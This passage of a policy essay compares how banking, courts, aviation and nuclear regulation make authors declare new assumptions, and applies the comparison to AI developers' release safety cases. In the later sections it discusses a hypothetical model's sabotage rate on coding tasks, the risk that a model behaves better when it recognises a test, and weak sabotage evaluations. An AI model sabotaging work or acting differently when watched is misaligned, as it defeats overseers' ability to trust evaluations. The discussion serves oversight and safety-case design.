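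*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found a related pattern in trading. Large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 times a quarter. Across 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013, banks exceeded this figure an average of 0.54 times a quarter, which is consistent with honest reporting. However, when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank exceeded its reported figure 1.17 more times in the following quarter. A bank that needs capital gains more from a low estimate, much as a more burdensome review raises C in the inequality.

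A bank's model might also simply fail in the same crisis that destroys its capital. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below it. A bank with five breaches may have a slightly worse model than one with four, but that difference is probably too small to explain such a large gap. This supports a causal reading, though less securely than the comparison of two banks lending to the same firm does.

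The choice of method can also hide optimism. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines how banks simulate losses, how long they assume they will hold an investment, and how much past data they use. Reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods. This is a correlation, and weak banks may differ from strong ones in other ways, but it shows that a reviewer could look for optimism in these choices.

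Of the available evidence, these studies come closest to measuring strategic assumptions. The researchers could observe how much the bank gained from a favourable estimate, compare that estimate with one from which the bank gained nothing, and check both against what happened. Reviewers can't do any of this with AI developers' safety arguments. They could still use part of the studies' design by asking a developer's staff to forecast the results of several tests before the staff know which tests will count towards the release decision.

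In response, regulators narrowed banks' choice of methods in later rules, known as Basel III, and limited how far banks' own models can reduce the capital they need. These limits work even if nobody detects the optimistic assumption, but they also penalise a bank whose low estimate is correct. The old fixed charges also gave banks a reason to prefer risky loans, which paid more but required the same capital as safe ones.

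## How courts extend old rules and when they demand that a change be admitted

Judges often decide cases that no rule quite covers, and they usually present the result as an application of an existing rule. Many legal scholars think law ought to develop this way. But courts can be strict when others do something similar. They require a federal agency that changes its policy to acknowledge the change, and they require an expert witness to explain how the data lead to the opinion.

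### From poison to motor cars

The standard example ends with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company*, which New York's highest court decided in 1916. Hunt, in *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, calls the decision epoch-making and notes that writers typically treat the cases leading up to it as a classic specimen of legal reasoning. In the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer was generally liable only to the person who had bought the product directly from it. Most people bought from dealers, so someone hurt by a defective product usually had no claim against its maker. The court allowed an exception for products that put human life in imminent danger, and the exception grew:

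1. In 1852 the court held a medicine maker liable to a woman who had taken poison from a jar labelled as dandelion extract, although the jar had reached her through a druggist.
2. In 1870 and 1873 it refused to apply the exception to a flywheel and a steam boiler.
3. In 1882 it applied the exception to a 90-foot scaffold that had collapsed under a painter.
4. In 1909 it applied the exception to a coffee urn that had exploded in a restaurant.
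5. In 1916 it applied the exception to a Buick with a defective wooden wheel.

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) is probably the best-known account of how courts extend old rules. Levi says that a judge notices a similarity between two cases, states the rule that the first one stood for, and applies that rule to the second. Wilson, in a review of the book with the same title, finds it hard to call this method logical but concedes that it seems to work over time.

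The new premise enters when the later judge decides what the earlier case established. In 1852 the exception seemed to cover things that are dangerous by nature, such as poison. In *MacPherson*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo took it to include anything reasonably certain to endanger life "when negligently made". Most machines, including cars, can kill if they are badly made, so the exception had displaced the rule.

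Sceptics doubt that anyone simply notices a similarity. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* illustrates their objection with a green hat and a green truck. The two share a colour but differ in many other ways, so a person who treats them as similar must already have a rule in mind about when colour matters. The claim "Model B is similar to model A" also depends on such a rule, which the invented company never states.

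Cardozo stated much of the change he was making. He insisted that the principle of imminent danger "does not change" even though the things it covers do, which makes the decision sound routine. But he also wrote that the rule from the poison case had "no longer that restricted meaning". Readers could see the rest of the change in the dissent by his colleague Willard Bartlett, who pointed out that the car had been going eight miles an hour, and that under the existing cases the maker of a horse-drawn carriage would not have been liable for the same broken wheel at the same speed.

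### Why small steps are often wise

The judges in the coffee urn case had to decide whether an urn was more like a scaffold or a boiler. They could do that without foreseeing what cars would do, and if they were wrong, the mistake mostly affected urns. But a judge who announces a general theory of manufacturers' duties has to be right about products that nobody has invented yet.

Small steps also let judges with different theories agree. One judge may think manufacturers should pay because they can best prevent accidents, and another because they can spread the cost over many customers. Both can accept that an exploding urn resembles a collapsing scaffold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". If the court had to settle its general premise first, it might take a long time to decide the injured customer's case.

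Precedent also limits what a judge can do. Cardozo had to explain why the flywheel and boiler cases did not rule out his conclusion, and Buick's lawyers could argue that they did. Levi thought this kind of argument gave the method much of its value. Because a category like "imminently dangerous" is ambiguous, the two sides can bring competing examples to court and argue about what it should mean, while everyone else keeps relying on most of the old rule.

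The same defence applies to much of what AI developers do. If a company had to justify every trivial update as though it were a new model, reviewers would have less time for the important changes. But the common law has a protection against drift, because a judge can review the whole line of cases and restate the rule, as Cardozo did. Nobody has to do this for a chain of equivalent medical devices.

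### Overruling by stealth

David Shapiro, in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), argues that all other restraints on judges depend on honesty. Statutes and precedents can hardly constrain a judge who believes one thing about them and writes another. His argument concerns only judges who write what they do not believe, so it offers no remedy when a judge sincerely mistakes a new rule for an old one. Likewise, a duty of candour would restrain only one of the three authors who might write "Model B is similar to model A", namely the one who does not believe it.

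Barry Friedman's definition of stealth overruling in *The Wages of Stealth Overruling* (2010) requires the same kind of knowledge. He told the ABA Journal's *Dead Precedents* that the hallmark of stealth overruling is that the justices know they are overruling a case and hide it. They may refuse to apply an old decision to new cases that its reasoning covers, or narrow it until almost nothing remains. His main example is the gradual weakening of *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision that requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody.

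One of those rights is to have a lawyer present during questioning. In *Florida v. Powell* (2010), Tampa police had told a suspect that he could talk to a lawyer before answering questions and that he could use his rights at any time during the interview. They had not specifically said that a lawyer could be present during the interview. The Supreme Court accepted the warning by seven votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Florida v. Powell*.

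The decision assumes that a suspect will infer from the two statements together that a lawyer may stay in the room. Justice John Paul Stevens thought that the warning, read naturally, "entirely omitted an essential element of a suspect's rights". Franze (2010) notes in *Death by a Thousand Cuts* that the majority saw little reason for police to risk experimenting with novel warnings, but declined to prescribe a fixed wording that would have stopped them.

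*Powell* may not be overruling by stealth, however. The court had already held that police need not recite the exact words of *Miranda*, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, was unlikely to want to weaken it. The majority could have honestly believed that the Tampa warning conveyed the right. The case is better evidence that plausible applications can narrow a precedent than that anybody planned to narrow this one.

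Friedman thinks the justices' motive is to avoid bad publicity. Lower courts and police understand that the law has changed, while the public hears that the precedent still stands. In the earlier inequality, public anger would be part of C, the cost of declaring the change. *Stealth Overruling & Much Ado About Dictum* (Blackman, 2010) quotes Friedman's claim that polls and studies of media reactions substantially support this explanation.

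A reviewer of Friedman's article, writing on the law site Jotwell, doubts that the public pays enough attention in the short run for this to work. The reviewer also sees a contradiction between Friedman's claims that lower courts understand these rulings perfectly well and that the rulings confuse them. That objection seems a little too strong, because a lower court can know that the justices dislike *Miranda* without knowing how they will decide the next case. The reviewer adds that the Supreme Court quietly undermined *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which had allowed racial segregation, for decades before it could overrule the decision openly, and few people now wish it had waited.

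The labels "holding" and "dicta" can also hide a departure from precedent. Judges must follow a precedent's holding, the part that decided the case, but may disregard its dicta, the remarks made along the way. Blackman surveyed more than 400 cases that draw this distinction and concluded that it is so subjective that judges can use it to evade a precedent without justifying the departure. The ABA Journal describes the reverse tactic, in which a justice puts a remark in one opinion hoping that somebody will use it against a precedent later. A premise can also gain authority through later use without anyone planning it, as Google DeepMind's claim about stealth and situational awareness may have done.

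### When a government agency changes its policy

American courts hold federal agencies to a more explicit rule about changing position than they apply to themselves. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single, non-literal swear word on television, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Commission admitted that it was breaking new ground, and the Court upheld the change. An agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, but it does not have to meet a higher standard because of the change.

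In the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), a unanimous court divided the test into two questions:

1. Did the agency change an existing policy?
2. If it did, did it show that it knew this and give good reasons for the new policy?

Courts demand that an agency admit a change when its new position is inconsistent with an earlier one. The agency need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one, or justify it in more detail than a policy on a new subject. But it must consider whether people have seriously relied on the old policy. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court found that the Labor Department had not done this adequately when it abandoned its decades-old position that car dealers did not owe service advisers overtime pay.

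This design avoids much of the trouble with novelty triggers. A lower court had wanted agencies to give a more substantial explanation whenever they changed policy, which would have raised C and given them a reason to deny that anything had changed. Under *Fox*, an agency that admits a change has to add little more than a paragraph and its reasons, but a court can throw out the whole decision if the agency hides the change.

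An agency can still avoid the second question by winning on the first, as the FDA largely did in *Wages*. In 2021 it refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarette products. Two applicants complained that the FDA had told them one thing in its guidance and then demanded another. It rejected their applications because they had not shown that sweet and fruit flavours had benefits over tobacco flavour. In its guidance, the FDA had recommended comparisons between products and expressed concern about flavours that attract children, but it had never explicitly asked for this comparison.

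The Supreme Court held that the FDA had "extended, not reversed" its guidance. It called the requirement a natural consequence and predictable outgrowth of what the agency had already said. It also noted that the companies' applications contained many attempts to compare the flavours, which suggested that they had understood what the FDA wanted.

Both points would help a reviewer decide whether a developer has honestly extended its framework. The reviewer could ask people who know the framework, but not the developer's new argument, what they think the framework requires. Outsiders' readings of OpenAI's safeguard rule only weakly support the claim that the company's own reading is predictable. The doctrine covers government agencies, so no judge will apply it to OpenAI.

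*Wages* also shows that an internal document may prove little. In a July 2021 memorandum, the FDA had called the lack of a randomised trial or long-term cohort study a "fatal flaw" likely to lead to an application's rejection, a much stricter standard than its public guidance. In August it issued a second memorandum that allowed for other evidence, but withdrew it eight days later. The companies suspected that the agency had secretly applied the first memorandum. The FDA said that neither had played any role, and the court accepted this because it presumes that officials act properly unless there is a strong showing of bad faith. By contrast, investigators who had a comparable document after the 737 MAX crashes could question the people who had written it.

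The FDA did not contest that it had made one error. It had told companies that their plans for keeping e-cigarettes away from children were "critical", but then, for efficiency, had not evaluated those plans. It argued that this made no difference because it had rejected other companies after reading nearly identical plans. The justices sent that question back to the lower court and told it not to assume that every such error requires a new decision. A court can therefore find that an agency changed its approach without saying so and still let the agency's decision stand.

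### When an expert's conclusion goes beyond the data

The test for expert witnesses is closer to the invented company's problem. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable and fits the case before a jury hears it. Judges may ask whether the method can be and has been tested, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it. The check applies when a party offers an expert's opinion, but in practice judges usually examine the opinion seriously only after the other side objects.

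A method can satisfy all of this and still not support the conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure, and the mice had a different kind of tumour.

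His side defended the general use of animal studies, but the court wanted to know how and why these experts could draw conclusions about this man from these mice. It held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word. If the invented company offered model A's test result in court as proof that model B is safe, its opponent could make the same objection, and the company could not answer it by arguing that sabotage tests are widely accepted.

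*Joiner* has drawbacks. The court gave no measure of how large a gap is too large, and appeal courts must leave most of that judgement to the trial judge. People with rare illnesses may lose their cases because nobody has done the right study. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, thought it could be legitimate for experts to weigh all the studies together even if none was sufficient alone. The ruling did not establish that PCBs are harmless, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency later classified them as a cause of cancer in humans. As with METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey, a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it has a gap.

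Some judges left weak expert reasoning for the jury to weigh instead of ruling on it themselves. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, cites this habit as one reason for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The rule now states that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets each requirement, including that it reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. The amendment mostly spelled out a burden that courts were already supposed to apply.

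### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who give expert opinions. If a technician types a question into an AI system and takes the printed answer to court without claiming any expertise, it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the answer is reliable. The federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the Rule 702 standards to the machine's output.

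The public could comment on the proposal until February 2026. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and required notice to the other side, but did not advance the proposal. Under the new draft, the party using the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced that output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

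Furman attaches a draft note listing what judges should consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the opponent has had access to it. The note also warns of "function creep", the use of a process for purposes its makers did not intend. It defines "similar" no better than an AI developer's framework does. But a party who relied on similarity would have to argue for it before a judge, against an opponent who had received notice.

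The rule may never take effect. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could do so more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium with technical experts for October, partly to decide whether any rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

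Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use an older rule instead. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his proposal to treat an AI system's statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't offer what another person told them as proof that it is true, and Bellin would extend that restriction, with its many exceptions, to what a chatbot told them. He openly proposes this extension of an old category as a change to its definition. The committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a machine in that way.

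Courts have had less occasion to test developers' claims about the safety of their systems than to consider AI output as evidence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court did not test the company's safeguards. In August 2025, a Miami jury reached a verdict that Tesla was partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is hard to tell which of Tesla's premises the jurors rejected.

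### What lawyers have to disclose

Lawyers often present new arguments as old ones, and the rules mostly allow it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments either have support in existing law or are non-frivolous arguments for changing it, but the lawyer does not have to say which.

In *Golden Eagle Distributing Corp. v. Burroughs Corp.*, a trial judge in California penalised lawyers for presenting an argument for extending the law as though existing law already supported it. An appeal court reversed him in 1986. It worried that judges would have to check whether every argument was correctly labelled as applying existing law or extending it, that lawyers would start fighting over the labels, and that fear of penalties would discourage vigorous advocacy. Reviewers of safety cases might well face the same problems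 if a developer had to classify every premise as old or new.

The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1993 wrote in its note that lawyers need not identify arguments for changing the law, but that courts should be more tolerant of those they do identify. Like the fast track, this rewards a declaration without requiring one. It probably helps most when an argument is weak enough for the lawyer to fear a penalty. A lawyer with a respectable argument still has good reason to present it as settled law.

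Lawyers have a firm duty to reveal opposing precedents. Under Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must disclose a decision from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse to the client, if the other side has failed to mention it. The duty does not cover precedents from other states or ones the lawyer never found. In an ordinary hearing, lawyers must volunteer adverse law but generally not adverse facts, because the opponent is supposed to look for those.

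### What a deployment decision lacks

These checks depend heavily on an opponent with a reason to look for the gap and a right to be heard. The e-cigarette companies searched years of FDA guidance for inconsistencies because their businesses were at stake. General Electric had a strong incentive to read the mouse studies closely. When an AI developer decides to release a model, usually nobody involved has the job of arguing the other side. In Anthropic's case, METR comes closest to that role, but it works by agreement with the company and has often reviewed models after their release.

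In court, someone other than the rule's author also decides whether the rule has changed. The FDA could call its requirement an extension of existing rules, but it needed the justices to agree. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether their safety arguments contain a new assumption.

The written record matters because the author has to complete it by the time the decision is made. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, and they reject better reasons that its lawyers think of later. Claude Opus 4.6's months of public use helped persuade METR that the risk was low, but by that standard they could not have justified the model's release, because they came after it.

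It is easier to find an AI developer's published reasons than an opponent who will challenge them, partly because laws such as SB 53 require publication. But a duty to publish reasons is weaker than a duty to answer objections. A developer can leave a criticism unanswered, whereas a government agency that ignores a serious objection may have to redo its decision.

Courts would be too slow to make AI developers admit when a safety argument relies on a new assumption. The FDA rejected the e-cigarette applications in 2021, and the Supreme Court did not rule until April 2025, when it sent one issue back to the lower court. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced its model several times. Courts also rule only on disputes that someone can afford to pursue and does not settle.

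Opponents also miss premises they share. In *Wages*, both sides assumed that the rule about changes of position applies to informal guidance as well as formal decisions. Since neither had argued the point, the Supreme Court stated that it would "assume, without deciding" that the rule applied. This is an easy and well-understood way to declare an assumption, and later courts know they can't cite *Wages* as having settled the question. A safety case could use the same wording when it assumes that two models are similar, and the next safety case couldn't then present that similarity as established.

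When only one side appears at a hearing, such as an application for an emergency order, legal ethics requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts he or she knows, including those that hurt the client's case, because nobody else will. Patent applicants' duty to the patent office follows similar logic. A release decision inside an AI company is much more like such a hearing than a trial, so the people presenting the safety case could reasonably be expected to present the evidence against it too. But an engineer who leaves a bad test result out of a safety case usually faces no penalty comparable to losing the right to practise, which a lawyer risks by breaking the rule.

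## How standards and regulators make authors declare what is new

The rules for aircraft and nuclear plants contain novelty triggers, so regulators do not have to wait for somebody to sue. A company that wants to change a design must first find out whether a trigger applies. Other standards apply to the argument itself and give each premise a labelled place where a reviewer can look for it.

### Novel features and changed aircraft

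The FAA certifies new aircraft against standards that its staff wrote with older aircraft in mind. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR's regularly updated online copy of the rules, the FAA writes extra standards, called special conditions, if it finds the existing ones inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature". Novelty alone is not enough, since a new kind of coffee machine in the galley would not make the strength rules inadequate. The FAA has to decide whether the existing standard covers the feature, which is close to the second test for an undeclared new assumption.

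The FAA's *Special Conditions* for a modified Cessna 525 covers a new load alleviation system. The modification added winglets, which put more load on the wing, and equipment that automatically reduced the load in gusts. The strength of the aircraft therefore depended partly on a device that could fail, and the FAA proposed conditions on how such systems and the structure interact. Because the system was new, the FAA identified this dependence before approval, but regulators still temporarily grounded aircraft with the system in 2019 after reports of malfunctions in flight.

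Most new airliners are versions of old ones. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again. Otherwise it can amend the old certificate, and the changed product rule determines which edition of the standards applies. The default is the current edition, but the manufacturer may use an older one for parts that the change does not affect, for changes that are not "significant", or where the current edition would be impractical or add little safety.

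A change counts as significant if, among other things, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider the change together with earlier ones, which guards against the kind of drift that builds up along a chain of medical devices. But checking the original assumptions requires knowing what they were. The first 737 was certified in 1967, and engineers who wanted to check its assumptions half a century later would have had to reconstruct many of them.

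Boeing avoided closer review of MCAS by presenting it as an addition to an existing system. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the pilots, whether or not they consider it new. They must also disclose any failure they have concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical features to the manufacturer until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

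These duties depend on what a system does, so a manufacturer gains little by giving it an old name. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to report any training that rewards a model for working unsupervised, even if they consider the model similar to the last one. Accident statistics can't yet show whether the 2020 act works, because airliner crashes are rare and manufacturers seldom certify new designs.

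### A slower pump and eight questions

Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), lets the operator of an American nuclear plant make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculations that show it is safe. The operator needs the NRC's approval first if the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or if the answer to any of eight questions is yes.

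In a hypothetical case, a plant operator wants to install an emergency cooling pump that takes longer to reach full speed than the present one. The pump runs only if a large pipe breaks and fills the containment building with steam. The safety analysis report limits the pressure in the building to 400 kilopascals. The computer program described in the report predicts a peak of 380 with the present pump and 405 with the slower one. The operator has also bought a newer program, which predicts only 375 with the slower pump.

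NRC guidance divides the decision into stages. The operator checks whether section 50.59 applies at all, then screens out changes that do not affect anything important. An emergency pump plainly matters, so the engineers go on to the eight questions, using the newer program's figure:

| Would the change... | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| make a known accident more than minimally more frequent? | No. The pump runs only after a pipe has broken. |
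| make important equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction? | No, if the new pump is as reliable as the old one. |
| make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse? | No, if the building holds. |
| make the consequences of a known malfunction more than minimally worse? | No, for the same reason. |
| make a different type of accident possible? | No. |
| make a malfunction with a different result possible? | No. A pump that fails to start has the same result as before. |
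| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release? | No. 375 is below 400. |
| depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis report? | Yes, unless the NRC has approved the newer program for this use. |

If the list ended at the seventh question, the operator could install the pump without the NRC's approval. The original program calculates a pressure above the limit, so the favourable answers depend on the premise that the newer program is right. An evaluation could omit that premise without containing a false sentence.

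### When a better method needs permission

Under the regulation, an operator that replaces one method with another must choose one the NRC has approved "for the intended application", so approval for a different use does not carry over automatically. An operator that changes one element of a method may go ahead only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same".

A conservative result is a more pessimistic one. Suppose the engineers keep the original program but assume that steam condenses faster on the cold walls, and the prediction for the slower pump falls from 405 to 398. The new result is less conservative. The definition gives no percentage for "essentially the same", so the engineers could argue that a difference of under 2 per cent is trivial, even though it brings the plant within its limit.

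An advisory committee told the NRC in 1999 that the criterion might allow no increase at all, and suggested "a minimal departure" instead. The commission kept the stricter wording. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, says the commission wanted only a little flexibility where new results are less conservative. NRC staff had already decided in 1997 that comparing the results of two different methods was not a valid way to judge a change. In the invented plant, such a comparison puts the pressure at 375 kilopascals instead of 380, which makes the slower pump look like an improvement. Using the original program for both pumps shows that the slower pump adds 25 kilopascals.

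The rule on changing part of a method is therefore stricter when the change gives a favorable result than when it gives an unfavorable one, which is the opposite of how motivated reasoning works. The rule on replacing a method is stricter still, because it applies even if the operator thinks the new method is more demanding. Anthropic replaced its placeholder tasks with tests that it considered stronger, and updated its policy afterwards. Under a rule like this one, someone outside the company would have had to agree to the replacement first.

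### What is known about how the nuclear rule performs

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for these decisions, but the NRC has found problems with the advice behind them. Its draft guide, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), followed reviews of operators' screenings and evaluations. Staff concluded that operators could misread an industry handbook that the NRC had endorsed in 2000.

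One passage seemed to let an operator compare a revised method with its previous revision, but the regulation requires a comparison with the method in the plant's safety analysis report, which may be several revisions older. Under another passage, a small pipe break need not count as a new type of accident if a larger break in the same area is "related" and has worse effects. The handbook's one-sentence summary left out "related". Anyone who relied on the summary could decide that a new type of accident was not new because an unrelated accident in the report was worse. NRC staff proposed defining an accident's type by its effect on the plant.

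The handbook had been in use for 16 years by then. It probably just shortened a sentence. The draft guide does not report how many operators were misled. The staff found the problem by reading screenings, which they could do because section 50.59 requires a written evaluation even when the operator concludes that it needs no approval.

The regulation also allows small changes to accumulate, because the baseline safety analysis report includes changes from the operator's earlier evaluations. If an operator revised its program twice and each revision lowered the prediction by 1 per cent, a prediction of 405 would fall to 397. Each revision might pass as "essentially the same" as the one before.

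The NRC's July 2026 proposal would relax the rule on methods. An operator could change a method without prior approval if it followed a programme for verifying and validating its models that the NRC had approved for that method. The agency's concern, a reasonable one, is that the current rule can discourage better analysis. Many plants still use old computer programs because switching to a more accurate one requires a licence amendment. Developers of new reactor designs have a further problem, since they often lack data at first and expect to improve their methods during operation.

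The proposal resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans and has a similar weakness, because the NRC would examine how the operator decides whether a model is credible but would no longer examine each new model before use. A separate change would let operators use calculated risks, such as the frequency of reactor core damage, to show that an accident or malfunction had become only minimally more likely. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC expects the whole package, which covers much more than these changes, to save up to $1.86 billion. Comments closed on 31 August.

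### What meeting a European standard proves

In the European Union, a company can often show that its product is legal by following a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must assume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity.

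Under the AI Act, a developer that meets harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Meeting a standard on quality management therefore gives no presumption about the system's accuracy. A developer that cites the standard as though it covered accuracy makes a new assumption without declaring it. Readers can easily check for this because harmonised standards normally contain an annex that matches their clauses to the law.

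A standard can also contain a poor premise. Any member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw recognition of the standard. In 2015 the Commission excluded one clause of a standard for earth-moving machines from the presumption of conformity, because following the clause did not ensure that drivers could see enough around them. Companies and injured workers cannot formally object themselves, so they have to persuade a government to do it.

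The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, and the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public consultation. Developers of general-purpose models can meanwhile use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

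The AI Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count.

### Giving premises a place on the page

Safety engineers have developed several ways to keep premises from going unnoticed in a written argument. Goal Structuring Notation, which Habli and colleagues use for their safety argument, is a type of diagram in which boxes for claims, called goals, lead down through strategies to evidence. An assumption has its own symbol, an oval marked "A", and so does a justification. The current version of the notation also lets a reviewer attach a challenge to any part of the diagram and mark that part as defeated. These features help only once someone has noticed the assumption,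 because an author who hasn't noticed it will leave it out of the diagram.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, addresses that problem with prompts, which are long lists of hazards, faults and weak arguments that the author has to consider. For many prompts, an author who thinks one does not apply must record why. In the earlier theory, readers could not tell whether a silent author had bad news or had never looked. Prompts largely remove the excuse of not having looked, but they cover only what the standard's writers thought of, and a tired author may mark many of them "not applicable" without considering each one.

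Assurance 2.0, the method the outside reviewers used on Google DeepMind's argument, deals more directly with the step from evidence to conclusion. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates the measured claim, which reports what a test found, from the useful claim, which states what the author wants to conclude. A theory has to connect the two by giving an established account of why that kind of evidence supports that kind of conclusion. Any condition the step depends on becomes a side-claim that needs its own support. Together, the supporting claims should guarantee the conclusion, and the author must flag any step where they do not.

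Bloomfield and Rushby think current AI evaluations mostly lack such theories. Testers try many inputs and attacks, but nobody has established how far the results apply to the deployed system. Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to supply theories instead of guidelines, ideally approved in advance so that authors can reuse them. This would save work, but an author could also cite an approved theory as precedent for a system it does not fit. The NRC's phrase "for the intended application" would be worth copying to guard against this.

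### One sentence rewritten

The invented company wrote, in effect, "Model B is similar to model A, which passed the sabotage test, so model B is safe to release." Suppose the test consisted of 400 tasks. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the argument might become:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Main claim | Model B will attempt sabotage in fewer than 1 per cent of its coding tasks at our company during the next three months. |
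| Measured claim | Model A attempted sabotage in none of 400 test tasks. |
| Theory | If the test tasks are a random sample of real work, no attempts in 400 means a true rate below 0.75 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. |
| Useful claim | Model A attempts sabotage in fewer than 0.75 per cent of real tasks. |
| Assumption | Model A did not behave better because it recognised the test. |
| Side-claim, new | Model B attempts sabotage no more often than model A. No earlier safety case has relied on this. |
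| Defeater, unresolved | Model B's extra training rewarded it for finishing long tasks unsupervised, which may have changed its behaviour. |

The word "similar" is now written out as a side-claim, which has no supporting evidence and an unanswered objection. The simplest remedy is to run the test on model B.

The original sentence also hid that the test was too small to support the release of model A, let alone model B. Even a perfect result on 400 tasks can't rule out a sabotage rate of 0.75 per cent, which would mean 75 attempts a day if the company gives the model 10,000 tasks a day. Once the claim was specific enough to check, finding either problem required no expertise in AI.

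### Does arguing for safety hide the danger?

Nancy Leveson would object that this exercise still starts by trying to show that the system is safe. She complains that authors look only for evidence of safety, and if they do, a better notation might just help them arrange it. She wants engineers to look for ways a system could cause harm, early enough to change the design.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the danger, and call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They disagree with Leveson about whether a safety case can include the arguments against it. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers attach defeaters to any part of the argument, write counter-cases for the opposite conclusion, and ask whether the evidence would also fit an unsafe system. An author can also start with the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

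That adopts much of Leveson's approach, but bias can return when the case is finished. The author must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk, and an author who believes in the system will probably find the refutations convincing. The reply is therefore much stronger if someone else raises the doubts and decides when they have been answered. Google DeepMind's own list of defeaters, for example, did not cover the premise that outsiders found weakest.

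Habli and colleagues defend safety cases mainly as a way of thinking. They accept that without the right mindset a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, as it did for the Nimrod aircraft. The appeal to mindset is plausible but hard to test, because defenders can blame any failed safety case on the wrong mindset.

The aircraft accident record offers some support for concentrating on premises. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from software that failed to meet its specification. The failures were in the safety requirements or the analysis behind them, as with MCAS. But this doesn't show that safety cases would have exposed the faulty premises, and Leveson could cite the same record to argue for better hazard analysis.

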